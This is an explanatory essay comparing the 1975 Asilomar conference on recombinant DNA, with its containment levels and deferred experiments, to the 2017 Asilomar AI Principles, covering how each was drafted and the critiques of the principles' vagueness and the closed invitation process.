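# The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles and the 1975 recombinant DNA conference

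## Why an AI conference was held at Asilomar in 2017

Asilomar is a conference centre on the Pacific coast at Pacific Grove, California. Scientists have met there twice to agree on rules for their own research, and both resulting documents bear its name. In February 1975 molecular biologists matched laboratory precautions to kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, a new way of moving genes between species. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, brought AI researchers, executives and scholars there for a conference called Beneficial AI 2017, which produced 23 short statements, the Asilomar AI Principles. There is less evidence than the shared name suggests that the second meeting was a deliberate echo of the first, although commentators often treat it as one.

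### Recombinant DNA and the moratorium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that a biologist makes by joining pieces from different organisms. The method depends on restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular sequences. Baltimore (2017) recalled in *Asilomar* that some of them leave "sticky ends" that can join up again, so a piece cut from one organism will attach to a piece cut from another. To get many copies of the result, the biologist puts it into a living cell, called the host, which copies the foreign DNA as it multiplies. A vector, either a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of bacterial DNA), carries the DNA into the host. The worry arose because the usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

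In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and a group at Stanford University joined DNA from Simian Virus 40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, to DNA from *E. coli*. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that the natural next step was to put the new molecule back into *E. coli*, but another scientist, Bob Pollack, objected, and Berg dropped the plan after discussing the hazards with colleagues and friends. The fear was that a gut bacterium carrying cancer genes could spread from a laboratory worker to everyone else. People at the time also raised concerns about drug-resistant microbes, new plant diseases, and *E. coli* that could digest cellulose. In January 1973 Berg organised a first, smaller meeting at Asilomar on laboratory biohazards, which dealt mainly with natural tumour viruses.

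Berg's experiment had been one group's project, but in the summer of 1973 Herbert Boyer described methods that made joining DNA far easier and worked with DNA from any two organisms. He was speaking at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a regular meeting of specialists. The audience was excited but almost immediately uneasy, and voted to write to the president of the US National Academy of Sciences to ask for a group to study the risks. The conference's two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote the letter and made it public. The Academy set up a committee under Berg in response.

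In July 1974 the committee called for a voluntary moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments until scientists could assess the danger. No law required the moratorium and some biologists disagreed with it, but according to Grace everyone complied. The committee also asked for an international meeting, and the moratorium was partly meant to allow time for one.

### The 1975 meeting

Participants met from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to lift the moratorium and, if so, under what conditions the work could go on. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. Without the journalists that makes 134, close to the 140 that Blue and Hogan (2024) give in *Getting democracy wrong*. The Academy sponsored the conference,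 with money from the National Cancer Institute and the National Science Foundation, and the organisers chose whom to invite.

Working groups had met beforehand to pick speakers and draft papers on the hazards. Most of the programme covered the science of how plasmids behave in gut bacteria and how to copy DNA from animal viruses and higher organisms. One part covered ethical and legal concerns arising from the experiments. In their free time, participants also held workshops on designing safer hosts and vectors, which Berg and colleagues credited with helping to produce the final agreement.

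The organisers of the 1975 conference excluded the genetic engineering of human beings and the use of recombinant DNA for weapons, though Grace suspects that worry about both had contributed to the concern that made the meeting possible. That left the risk of accidents, which the attendees could do something about.

The organising committee wrote a provisional statement at the end of the third day. In the last session the participants argued over it section by section, proposed new wording, and voted on the amended propositions by a show of hands. The overwhelming majority supported letting most of the research proceed, provided that each experiment had adequate containment (measures to keep the organisms in the laboratory). The committee then redrafted the text to reflect the votes and some later written comments.

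Berg and colleagues described the acceptance of the organisers' document as nearly unanimous. Grace names three prominent scientists who voted against it. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the moratorium letter but soon changed his mind. Joshua Lederberg, like Watson, was a Nobel laureate. Stanley Cohen had helped invent the method under discussion and, with Boyer, had published the first successful experiment in putting recombinant DNA into bacteria.

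### How AI researchers took up the precedent

Asilomar became shorthand for scientists confronting a danger before anyone forces them to. Blue and Hogan describe similar later meetings on synthetic biology, geoengineering and human gene editing. Berg helped organise the gene-editing meeting in 2015.

AI researchers had already met at Asilomar in 2009. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI, with Bart Selman of Cornell University as co-chair. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, 19 of whom appear in the group photograph from the meeting on 21–22 February 2009.

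Horvitz and Selman, the panel's co-chairs, wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that the main reason for choosing Asilomar was that it "is simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". The "broad symbolism of the location" came second. They shared the 1975 biologists' aim of social responsibility and hoped to write a report as crisp and readable as theirs. "However, the symbolism stops there", they added. The biologists had met during a moratorium, facing a sudden new power over genetic material. AI researchers in 2009 had seen steady progress that they found a little disappointing, and the panel was on the whole sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers.

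Deccan Herald's *Oversmart robots have scientists worried*, a reprint of a July 2009 New York Times report, attributes the association's choice of Asilomar to the fact that it "purposefully evoked" the 1975 meeting. The article omits the more important half of the co-chairs' written explanation.

Selman returned to the comparison about five years later, when a good fraction of AI researchers had become more concerned. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides on FLI's website, Selman pointed to two advantages the biologists had. Their experiments posed immediate risks to researchers and the public, and physical containment dealt with much of that risk. Selman thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that it would be much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, which already existed, or the autonomous systems that self-driving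 cars need. Selman preferred to build safeguards into the AI systems themselves.

People concerned about AI liked to cite the 1975 conference as a success. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI, examined it more systematically "to check whether that basic story is true". Grace interviewed Berg, Baltimore and the geneticist George Church for the resulting 2015 case study. The study grew out of a conversation with Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell about why AI safety work looked unpromising: the problem was new and complicated, few eminent scientists worried about it, the proposed remedies had little use if the danger never came, nobody would know for a long time whether they worked, and action had to start at least fifteen years ahead. Grace asked how many of these difficulties the biologists had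 also faced.

### Who came in 2017, and on what terms

FLI had already held one AI conference, in Puerto Rico in January 2015. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), by a physicist who co-founded the institute, describes it at length. The meeting produced an open letter supporting safety research and a $10 million donation from Elon Musk. FLI used the donation, with additional money from the Open Philanthropy Project, to fund 37 research teams. The Asilomar gathering began with a workshop on 4 and 5 January 2017, where those teams presented work on topics such as how a machine might learn human values and how to verify that a system behaves as intended. One panel debated recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI system might improve itself or its successors at a growing pace.

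The main conference opened with a reception that evening and ended at lunch on Sunday 8 January. Friday's sessions covered progress since the Puerto Rico conference and the economics of automation. Saturday morning's sessions covered whether and how anyone would build human-level AI, and the afternoon's covered superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Sunday's sessions dealt with law, policy and ethics (Conn, 2017, *Beneficial AI 2017*). The speakers included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Nick Bostrom and Musk. Representatives of Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union sat on the policy panel. The sponsors were Musk, the investors Jaan Tallinn and Alexander Tamas, the Open Philanthropy Project, and the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines.

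Conn's list of attendees has nearly 160 names, almost exactly the size of the 1975 meeting. Blue and Hogan put attendance at over 1,000, which cannot be right. They may have confused the attendees with the people who signed the principles afterwards.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who attended, described the mood in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017). He shared a car from the airport with two computer science professors, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and a UN chemical weapons inspector. He saw the event as partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research". One well-received talk, on breaking the taboo around the subject, included the story of a postdoc who had studied it in secret and then learned that his professor was doing the same. Alexander thought the programme was shrewd because researchers who would not have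 travelled to hear about superintelligence could come for the sessions on jobs and weapons and hear about it anyway.

Alexander named few participants, because the conference policy discouraged reports of who said what. FLI called the arrangement a "FrieNDA", a pun on "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). It posted talks and slides only with the speaker's approval, but ended up posting nearly everything. The 1975 organisers, by contrast, let 21 journalists attend, but promised participants that the tape recordings would serve only as an archive, and then asked the Academy to forbid copying them.

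### Drafting the 23 principles

In *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that its purpose was to "discern the AI community's shared vision for AI, should it exist". Governments, universities and professional bodies had recently published many reports on AI. To prepare, Lucas Perry of FLI read them and extracted every opinion on how to manage the technology. Other staff grouped similar opinions, cut the bureaucratic wording and added some views that influential people had expressed only in talks. About a month before the conference, FLI sent the list to the participants, asked for corrections and further principles, and revised it heavily in response.

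At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles that interested them most. They returned detailed comments, some new principles and, in several cases, different wordings of the same principle. Alexander's lunchtime discussion, which a philosophy professor moderated, was calm, but he heard that other groups "did everything short of come to blows". FLI then surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle and kept only those that at least 90% of them supported.

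At that threshold, sixteen people could block a principle if everyone on Conn's list voted, whereas in 1975 the objections of Watson, Lederberg and Cohen changed nothing. Some principles passed with more than 97%. Tegmark regretted the loss of a principle against strong assumptions about whether advanced AI would have or need consciousness. It went through many drafts, the last of which replaced "consciousness" with "subjective experience", and got 88%. A sign-up sheet with the 23 principles that passed went round the auditorium, and FLI published the principles for others to sign.

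### Was the venue deliberate?

The most direct claim about why Asilomar was chosen comes from a 2023 Quartz article, *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics*, which says the venue "was picked deliberately" because geneticists had met there in 1975. The article doesn't attribute this to anyone.

FLI's written accounts from the time do not support this claim. Conn presented the conference as a sequel to Puerto Rico, as did CSER (2017), the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose founders spoke there. Neither mentioned 1975, nor did FLI's description of the drafting or its *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Most strikingly, the epilogue of *Life 3.0*, which Tegmark began on the flight home from Asilomar, covers the founding of FLI in detail but does not mention the biologists. Tegmark's spoken welcome to the conference, which FLI put online as a video,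 would be the natural place for a mention of 1975.

Silence is weak evidence, though, and the circumstances suggest otherwise. Horvitz and Selman were both on the scientific organising committee for 2017, and eight years earlier they had written that Asilomar's symbolism was one reason they went there. Seven of the 19 people in the 2009 photograph returned in 2017. Grace also attended and spoke at the workshop. The organisers almost certainly knew what had happened at the site.

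The organisers' knowledge of the 1975 conference does not show that they chose Asilomar because of it. Asilomar is a pleasant place within driving distance of San Francisco, and FLI held its other big AI conferences, in 2015 and 2019, in Puerto Rico, which has no such history. Most likely, the organisers chose Asilomar mainly because it was a good venue and secondarily for its symbolism, as Horvitz and Selman said of the 2009 meeting, but this is an inference from an earlier event that involved only some of the same people. Blue and Hogan go further and argue that FLI drew on the 1975 model, but they base this on similarities (an invitation-only meeting, a set of principles, a later call for a pause) rather than on anything the organisers said about their intentions.

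The name Asilomar alone was enough to bring the 1975 conference to mind. Alexander's post about the 2017 conference does not mention the earlier one, but the first reader to comment on the post did.

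## What the 1975 statement and the 2017 principles tell researchers to do

A biologist could look up a planned experiment in the 1975 statement and find out what kind of laboratory it needed. The 2017 principles describe what the signatories wanted from AI, but researchers mostly have to work out the precautions themselves. Yet both texts are based on the idea that care should be in proportion to danger, and both use the word "commensurate".

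### Matching containment to risk

In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) said biologists should make containment part of the design of every experiment and match its effectiveness to the estimated risk "as closely as possible". They admitted that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they recommended starting with stricter protection than might prove necessary and relaxing it as knowledge improved.

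The 1975 statement says biological containment should do the most to stop recombinant DNA from spreading. It tells researchers to choose a host too delicate to survive in nature and a vector that can grow only in that host. Physical containment, such as safety cabinets and restricted rooms, adds a further margin of safety. Careful laboratory technique does too, which is why the statement calls training essential. A laboratory with a proven weak host may need less physical protection, but researchers must rigorously test a "disarmed" host or vector before relying on it.

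The statement has four levels of containment, and each adds precautions to the one below.

Minimal containment was for experiments whose hazards biologists could assess accurately and expected to be slight. It meant following the ordinary rules of a clinical microbiology laboratory. Workers wear laboratory coats, use plugged or mechanical pipettes, promptly disinfect anything contaminated, and do not eat, drink or smoke in the laboratory.

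Low-risk containment is for experiments that create new kinds of organism but probably don't make the host much more harmful, change its place in the environment or make infections untreatable. It adds a ban on pipetting by mouth. Only laboratory staff may enter, and they use safety cabinets for work that is likely to release fine droplets, such as blending.

The moderate level covers experiments that might well produce something with a significant potential to cause disease or disrupt an ecosystem. Workers handle infectious material with gloves and transfer it inside cabinets. Filters protect the vacuum lines, and the laboratory keeps its air pressure below that of the surroundings, so that air leaks in rather than out. This is also the lowest level that requires a weakened host and vector, whose ability to multiply outside the laboratory must be "appreciably impaired".

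High-risk containment was for organisms that could do severe harm. It required air locks between the laboratory and the rest of the building, a change of clothes on entry, a shower on every exit, treatment of exhaust air and waste, and hosts and vectors that had passed rigorous tests. Engineers had already designed such facilities for highly infectious microbes, and clinical laboratories already followed the rules of the minimal level. The biologists could therefore borrow most of their physical precautions from people who worked with dangerous germs, but the use of weakened hosts and vectors was new.

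### Three experiments under the 1975 scheme

Under the 1975 statement, joining DNA from two species of bacteria that already exchange genes in nature requires only minimal containment, unless the particular experiment poses its own hazard. If the two species do not normally exchange genes, the experiment creates a new kind of organism and needs at least low-risk containment. It needs moderate or high containment if one of the species causes disease, or if the new DNA gives the host an ability that changes how it lives in its environment. *E. coli* that digests cellulose, one of the early worries about the technique, would presumably fall into this last group. Making an established human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics also requires moderate or high containment, depending on how virulent the organism is.

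A harder case is that of a biologist who cuts up a monkey's DNA at random and copies the unidentified pieces in bacteria. Berg and colleagues considered experiments of this general type the most difficult to assess. DNA from warm-blooded animals, and from primates in particular, was more likely than other DNA to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The biologist therefore needs a moderate-risk laboratory and a host and vector shown to have little ability to grow outside it. The *E. coli* strains that would meet this condition were still under development in 1975, so the biologist would probably have had to wait.

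A piece of the monkey DNA does not have to stay at that level once the biologist has fully characterised it. It then falls under the rules for purified segments of virus DNA. Harmless segments can go into existing vectors at the moderate level, and drop to the low level when safer hosts and vectors become available. Purified DNA with a known function and no toxic effects needs only low-risk containment, whatever its source. DNA from a frog or an insect starts at the low level, with the safest host and vector available, if the animal makes no dangerous product. Precautions depend partly on what the biologist knows about the DNA, so a laboratory has a practical reason to find out more.

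The scheme also covers the experiment that started the debate, Berg's plan to put DNA from the monkey tumour virus SV40 into *E. coli*. Biologists could join DNA from animal viruses to a bacterial vector and copy it in bacteria, but only at the moderate level and with a demonstrably weakened host and vector.

The third biologist wants to clone the gene for a toxin. No laboratory is good enough, because this is one of the experiments that Berg and colleagues thought nobody should yet do. They put three kinds of work in this deferred class:

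- cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, which Berg and colleagues defined as Classes III, IV and V in the US health department's classification of disease agents;
- cloning DNA that contains toxin genes;
- growing more than 10 litres of culture with recombinant DNA that can make a product harmful to people, animals or plants.

The 1975 statement rules out experiments with toxin genes at any volume. It rules out experiments that make other harmful products when they use more than 10 litres of culture. This is the only measured threshold in its recommendations.

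The ban on these experiments was temporary. It applied "at this time", given the hosts, vectors and containment then available, but the statement doesn't specify who would decide when these had become good enough. Oddly, it also assigns no type of experiment to the high-risk level alone. That level appears only as part of "moderate or high", and the biologist has to choose between the two.

Much else in the scheme depends on judgement, because words such as "significant" and "appreciably" separate one level from the next. Berg and colleagues called the assignments "interim" and left each investigator responsible for deciding whether special circumstances required more containment than they had suggested. The statement was not binding. They urged scientists to use it as a guide until national bodies finished their own codes of practice. A British working party had already reported in January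 1975, and the US National Institutes of Health had set up an advisory committee.

The statement also contains duties that apply at every level. The head of a laboratory must tell the staff about the hazards before an experiment begins. Workers need training in containment and emergency procedures. Berg and colleagues also recommended regular health checks, including blood tests. The participants agreed to make improved hosts and vectors freely available to other investigators.

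Finally, the 1975 statement lists questions that nobody could yet answer, including how well laboratory bacteria survive outside, whether added DNA helps or hinders them, and whether such DNA could infect higher organisms. Molecular biologists did not usually do the experiments needed to answer them, so Berg and colleagues wanted them to work with specialists in infection and microbial ecology. Berg and colleagues wanted answers before anyone used the technique on a large scale.

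### The 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) begin with a short preamble about the "amazing opportunities" that AI will offer if these principles guide its development. The principles, most of them one sentence long, follow in three groups.

Principles 1 to 5, "Research Issues", concern how the field should work. The goal of research should be "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence" (1). Investment in AI should come with funding for research on how to make it beneficial (2). The four sample questions for that research range from how to stop AI systems malfunctioning or getting hacked to what legal and ethical status they should have. Researchers and policy-makers should have a "constructive and healthy exchange" (3). The field should have a culture of "cooperation, trust, and transparency" (4), and teams should "actively cooperate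 to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" (5).

The largest group, "Ethics and Values", contains principles 6 to 18. Some of these describe properties AI systems should have. Systems should be safe and secure throughout their working lives, "verifiably so where applicable and feasible" (6). If a system causes harm, people should be able to find out why (7). A system that takes part in a judicial decision should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit (8). People should have assurance that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems will "align with human values" (10), and all systems should be compatible with human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity (11).

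The rest of the group is about people and power:

- Designers and builders of advanced systems are "stakeholders in the moral implications" of their use and misuse (9).
- People should have the right to "access, manage and control the data they generate" (12), and the use of AI on personal data must not "unreasonably curtail" their liberty (13).
- AI should benefit as many people as possible (14), and its economic gains should go to all of humanity (15).
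- Humans should choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI systems (16).
- Those who control highly advanced AI should use that power to improve the social and civic processes that a healthy society depends on, rather than subvert them (17).
- "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided" (18).

Principles 19 to 23, "Longer-term Issues", deal with AI much more capable than that of 2017. Since experts disagree about how capable AI will become, people should avoid strong assumptions about its upper limits (19). Advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, so people should manage it with matching care and resources (20). They must plan for and reduce AI's risks, especially catastrophic or existential ones, in proportion to the expected impact (21). Systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or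 number must be subject to "strict safety and control measures" (22). Superintelligence should serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and benefit all of humanity "rather than one state or organization" (23).

Nineteen of the 23 principles use "should", and three (13, 21 and 22) use "must". Principle 9 uses neither, because it describes designers and builders as having a responsibility without stating what they ought to do. The 1975 statement also usually uses "should", so the choice of verb matters less than what follows it. The 1975 statement may specify gloves, a shower or a particular kind of host, whereas the 2017 principles usually give a goal, often with a qualifier such as "unreasonably" or "where applicable and feasible" that leaves the reader to decide how far the goal applies.

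Many of the principles also leave open who should carry them out. At most four assign responsibility to people: teams developing AI in 5, designers and builders in 9, "humans" in 16 and "we" in 19. The subject of the others is usually AI systems, investments, risks or prosperity. Principle 15, for example, does not specify whether companies should voluntarily share the wealth AI creates or governments should tax it.

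Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018), a research team of the Federation of German Scientists, give the most detailed reading of the individual principles in *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*. They found several places where the wording covers less than a reader might assume. Principle 12 gives people rights over data they generate, but not over data that others collect about them. Principle 9 seems to exempt the builders of simpler systems because it is limited to "advanced" ones. Principle 18 is a warning about an arms race and does not outlaw the weapons themselves.

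They are less convincing on principle 19, which they criticised for setting no "red lines" for AI development. That principle is advice about forecasting, and researchers who follow it will not assume that AI must stop short of some level of ability, which gives them a reason to want red lines.

Francesca Rossi, a signatory then at IBM, told the Future of Life Institute that principle 10 should apply to systems that work closely with people as well as to highly autonomous ones.

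### A team that uses AI to build its successor

The 2017 principles should be tested in the same way as the 1975 statement, using a case that is now routine. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, a British government explainer from November 2026, AI companies increasingly use their own systems to help build the next generation. AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge the results. A team working this way might want to know what the principles require of it.

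It's not clear that principle 22 applies, because it covers systems "designed to recursively self-improve". The team could reply that it designed its system to write software, and that people still make the important decisions. The AI Security Institute reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a process that needs no human intervention. By that definition, principle 22 does not yet apply to the team, and the principle contains no test for when it will. A more natural reading is that a system is close enough to count if its makers use it to develop its replacement faster.

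If principle 22 applies, the team must adopt "strict safety and control measures". The team might cut the system off from the internet, have people review every change to the code, or pay outsiders to test each new version. Any of these could count as strict, and the principle gives no way to tell whether one is enough or all three are too few. Bartosch and colleagues thought the wording suited the subject, but pointed out that it allows the work to continue under such measures and leaves out the possibility of a ban.

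Principle 21 adds that the team's efforts must be commensurate with the expected impact of the risk. Conn (2017), in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, asked six researchers and philosophers about this principle. The philosopher Patrick Lin generally agreed with it but worried that "commensurate" could refer to the probability of a disaster, the damage it would do, or the product of the two, which can lead to different conclusions. A disaster that would affect everyone on Earth but has a 0.000001 per cent chance of happening would seem to warrant almost no effort if judged by its probability, but a great deal if judged by its damage. Lin thought that such enormous stakes "might break the math", so multiplying the two did not settle the matter for him.

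Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, had a different objection, that attention should be proportional to the good it would do, so a smaller risk may deserve more of it if the larger one is intractable. Soares offered a replacement with "more teeth", which describes an enormous accident risk from machines that can learn and plan as well as humans and calls for "extraordinary care" in developing them. This warning is stronger, but it wouldn't help the team much either, because it specifies no precaution and no point at which to stop.

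Principle 5 is about cooperating to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. Bartosch and colleagues objected in 2018 that these standards did not yet exist. Cooperation also depends on what rivals do. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), the AI professor Susan Craw thought the principle would be "quite difficult to police", except by people accepting it.

The principles about AI systems in general also apply to the successor, and principle 10 comes closest to a stopping rule. If the successor will be highly autonomous and the team cannot assure anyone that its goals align with human values, the team should not build it in that form. This is a demanding constraint if the team takes it literally, but the principle does not define assurance, so the team would judge its own evidence. The 1975 statement is clearer about the biologist with the toxin gene, who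 should not do the experiment yet.

### The two texts side by side

The biologists could be so specific partly because they had a narrow subject, organisms that might escape from a laboratory and cause harm. Their statement mentions that serious problems may arise when industry, medicine and agriculture use the technique on a large scale, but it contains no rules for them. It also doesn't address weapons, privacy or who should profit, all of which the 2017 principles cover. A goal like the fair distribution of wealth would be hard to turn into a rule as specific as a containment level.

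AI researchers in 2017 also had no equivalent of the high-risk laboratory to borrow. In Conn's *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (2017), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who had signed the principles, said that the field was "far from offering any settled scientific solutions" to most of the issues they raised. He valued them as a list of "the most important unfinished technical work". That description fits principle 10 in particular, and it makes the principles more like the list of unanswered questions in the closing pages of the 1975 statement than like its containment levels.

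The biologists expected their statement to change. In it, they called "continuing reassessment" essential and suggested annual workshops, some of them international. The 2017 principles have no such clause, although the institute presented them as the beginning of a conversation and quoted the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who called them "a work in progress".

| | 1975 statement | 2017 principles |
|---|---|---|
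| Who has duties | Biologists who plan or run recombinant DNA experiments, with guidance for the agencies concerned | Often unspecified; AI teams (5), designers and builders (9), "humans" (16) and "we" (19) |
| What triggers a duty | The source of the DNA, what is known about it, the host and vector, and the volume of culture | Broad conditions, such as a system that is highly autonomous (10) or designed to improve itself (22); many principles apply at all times |
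| What to do | Use the containment level for that type of experiment, or a higher one if circumstances require it | Pursue the stated goal; the choice of measures is open |
| What the text rules out | Three kinds of experiment, until containment improves | No type of experiment; unreasonable limits on liberty (13) and superintelligence that serves only one state or organisation (23) |
| How to revise it | Continuing reassessment, possibly through annual workshops | No procedure |

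## Whether the principles were too vague and the meeting too closed

Defenders of the 2017 principles think a broad statement suited a new and scattered field. Some critics wanted firmer wording, closer to what the biologists produced. Others object to the 1975 model itself, in which invited experts decide what the danger is and what to do about it. At least one critic holds both objections.

### The case for a broad statement

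The Future of Life Institute wanted to find out whether the field had a shared vision, not to write a rulebook. In a newsletter sent out afterwards, it described the small groups as looking for "basic principles we could all agree on" and the results as "aspirational goals".

The philosopher Patrick Lin, who attended and signed, told Gizmodo that the principles were a "standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity". In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), he explained that lawyers, doctors and architects need training and licences, so it is clear whom a professional code of ethics covers. But anyone who can write code can work on AI, even without qualifications. A detailed code would therefore have had no profession to apply to. Molecular biologists were much easier to organise in 1975. Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) described them as a largely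 self-regulating community with common aims, and most of their money came from public funders.

Lin also thought norms could work without legal penalties. His example was the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States had not signed but, he said, had followed "so far" because the consequences of breaking such a strong norm would be too serious. He didn't expect principles to be enough for AI, and told Conn "we're going to be in for a rough ride" if they were the main line of defence.

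Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the conference's organisers, defended the vagueness. The first principle calls for "beneficial intelligence" without defining it, and Aguirre told Gizmodo that he hoped people would "interpret it in many ways". He wanted developers to think about the consequences of their tools as well as make them stronger and faster.

Scott Alexander defended the meeting more than the text. On Slate Star Codex he called it a "wildly successful" effort to make AI safety a normal subject. Eminent researchers, including public sceptics of superintelligence, heard other eminent people call for an end to the taboo on the subject and saw the audience applaud. Each knew that the others had heard it too. Alexander thought this created common knowledge that everyone valued the research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". If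 that was the main achievement, the wording of the principles hardly mattered.

Katja Grace's 2015 study supports the broad approach only indirectly, since it predates the principles. Grace compared recombinant DNA with AI on the features that made AI safety work look unpromising, and found some similarities. Both risks were hard to reason about, and in both cases a mistake might be too damaging to learn from. AI looked more novel, because the feared outcomes included government by non-humans, whereas a new germ would still require familiar precautions such as gloves and quarantine. Safety work on recombinant DNA also had more support from leading scientists in the field.

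The largest difference was in timing. AI safety work mostly aimed at dangers fifteen years or more away, while the biologists were dealing with experiments they could already do and had put on hold. David Baltimore told Grace that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years off because they were busy with what was already possible. As far as Grace could tell, every containment level in the 1975 statement, and even the list of deferred experiments, applied to work that was already feasible. Precautions are much easier to match to an experiment that someone can describe.

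This is a good argument for leaving principles 19 to 23 broad, but a poor one for the rest. By 2017 companies were already collecting personal data, and some American courts were using risk-scoring software in bail and sentencing decisions. Blue and Hogan point out that researchers had documented many harms from existing systems and that remedies were available. Even Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who signed the principles, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that the conference had neglected nearer-term risks. He wanted more discussion of how to make AI systems explain what they have learned, which would be useful long before anyone built a superintelligence.

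### Objections to the wording

Alexander was enthusiastic about the meeting but called most of the principles "generic platitudes", such as the idea that the benefits of AI should go to everybody. Watching "a bunch of geniuses" debate such sentences reminded him of people in sensory deprivation tanks, who hallucinate because they have too little to perceive. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, called the principles "weak and speculative" in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation* (2023).

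Weld said that many of the principles would hold just as well if you replaced "artificial intelligence" with biotechnology, big data or pesticides. This is true of the principles on sharing prosperity and avoiding an arms race, which is a weakness if the aim was to guide AI researchers in particular. The 1975 rules on hosts and vectors could not be applied to other fields in this way.

He also thought principle 18, on avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons, lacked "any operational form". An arms race involves at least two sides, so each can blame the other, promise not to race, and keep making its own weapons more accurate.

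The most constructive critic was Bill Hibbard, who writes on AI ethics. He had attended FLI's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico but was not invited to Asilomar. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, identified ambiguities in the principles. Under the principles, AI should conform to human values, but people's values conflict. Those who control AI should improve the processes on which a healthy society depends, but people disagree about what a healthy society is. Shared prosperity could mean subsistence payments for people who lose their jobs and enormous wealth for the owners of the machines. The public would have to trust "technology elites" to resolve these ambiguities reasonably.

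Hibbard proposed making the purpose and means of every advanced AI system public. The principles require transparency only when a system causes harm or takes part in a judicial decision. He found this far too narrow, since many effects of advanced AI will be too subtle for people to notice, and he refused to sign because signing would mean accepting the omission. He expected the objection that publishing methods would help bad actors, and replied that they would still need large amounts of data and computing power, which governments could detect. He also expected the objection that companies would lose their competitive advantage. He agreed that they would, but thought the stakes justified it.

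The proposal is demanding and may be unwise, but a company could tell whether it was complying. This weakens the argument that nobody could have written anything more definite in 2017.

Blue and Hogan criticise several principles individually, with mixed success. They object to the first principle's contrast between "undirected" and "beneficial" intelligence because something uncontrolled can still do good and something controlled can do harm. That is true, but the principle only sets a goal for research and doesn't imply that directed intelligence is always beneficial. Lin makes the better objection that it is rarely possible to benefit everybody, so the word "beneficial" hides a decision about whose interests to sacrifice.

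On principle 3, Blue and Hogan ask what a "healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers would be, and whether policy-makers should be in harmony with an industry they may have to regulate. The second worry holds only if "healthy" means friendly, but a healthy exchange can be hostile. On principle 12, they repeat the point Bartosch and colleagues made in 2018 about data that others collect. The year before, Hibbard had noticed that the principle gives people control of their data but no explicit say in how AI systems use it.

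Principle 14 says AI should benefit as many people as possible, but Blue and Hogan complain that it doesn't explain how this could happen in an unequal world. Lin worries that someone might follow it too literally. Counting the people who benefit could justify serious harm to a small group, which is why many ethical traditions also recognise rights and duties.

### What the 90% threshold did

FLI's 90% rule may have favoured principles that nobody could oppose, and some of the signatories' comments are consistent with this. "How could I disagree?" Weld said of principle 21, on planning for risks. "Who can object to the safety one?" Lin said of principle 6.

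A specific rule can lose votes for more reasons than a vague one. Suppose a draft of principle 22 had required outside testing of any system that can improve itself. Some attendees might have voted against it because they preferred to cut such systems off from the internet, others because they thought testing was too weak, and others because they thought it was premature. All of them could support the actual wording, "strict safety and control measures".

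Signatories could also support the same words for incompatible reasons. Principle 19 advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. Weld agreed with it "as a scientist", but it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, which he thought distracted from job losses and terrorists misusing AI. Roman Yampolskiy, another signatory, told the Future of Life Institute that people should assume AI will become "maximally capable" and prepare for that. The survey counted both men as agreeing with the principle. Weld said he was "a little bit torn" about signing the list, but did so because he liked its spirit.

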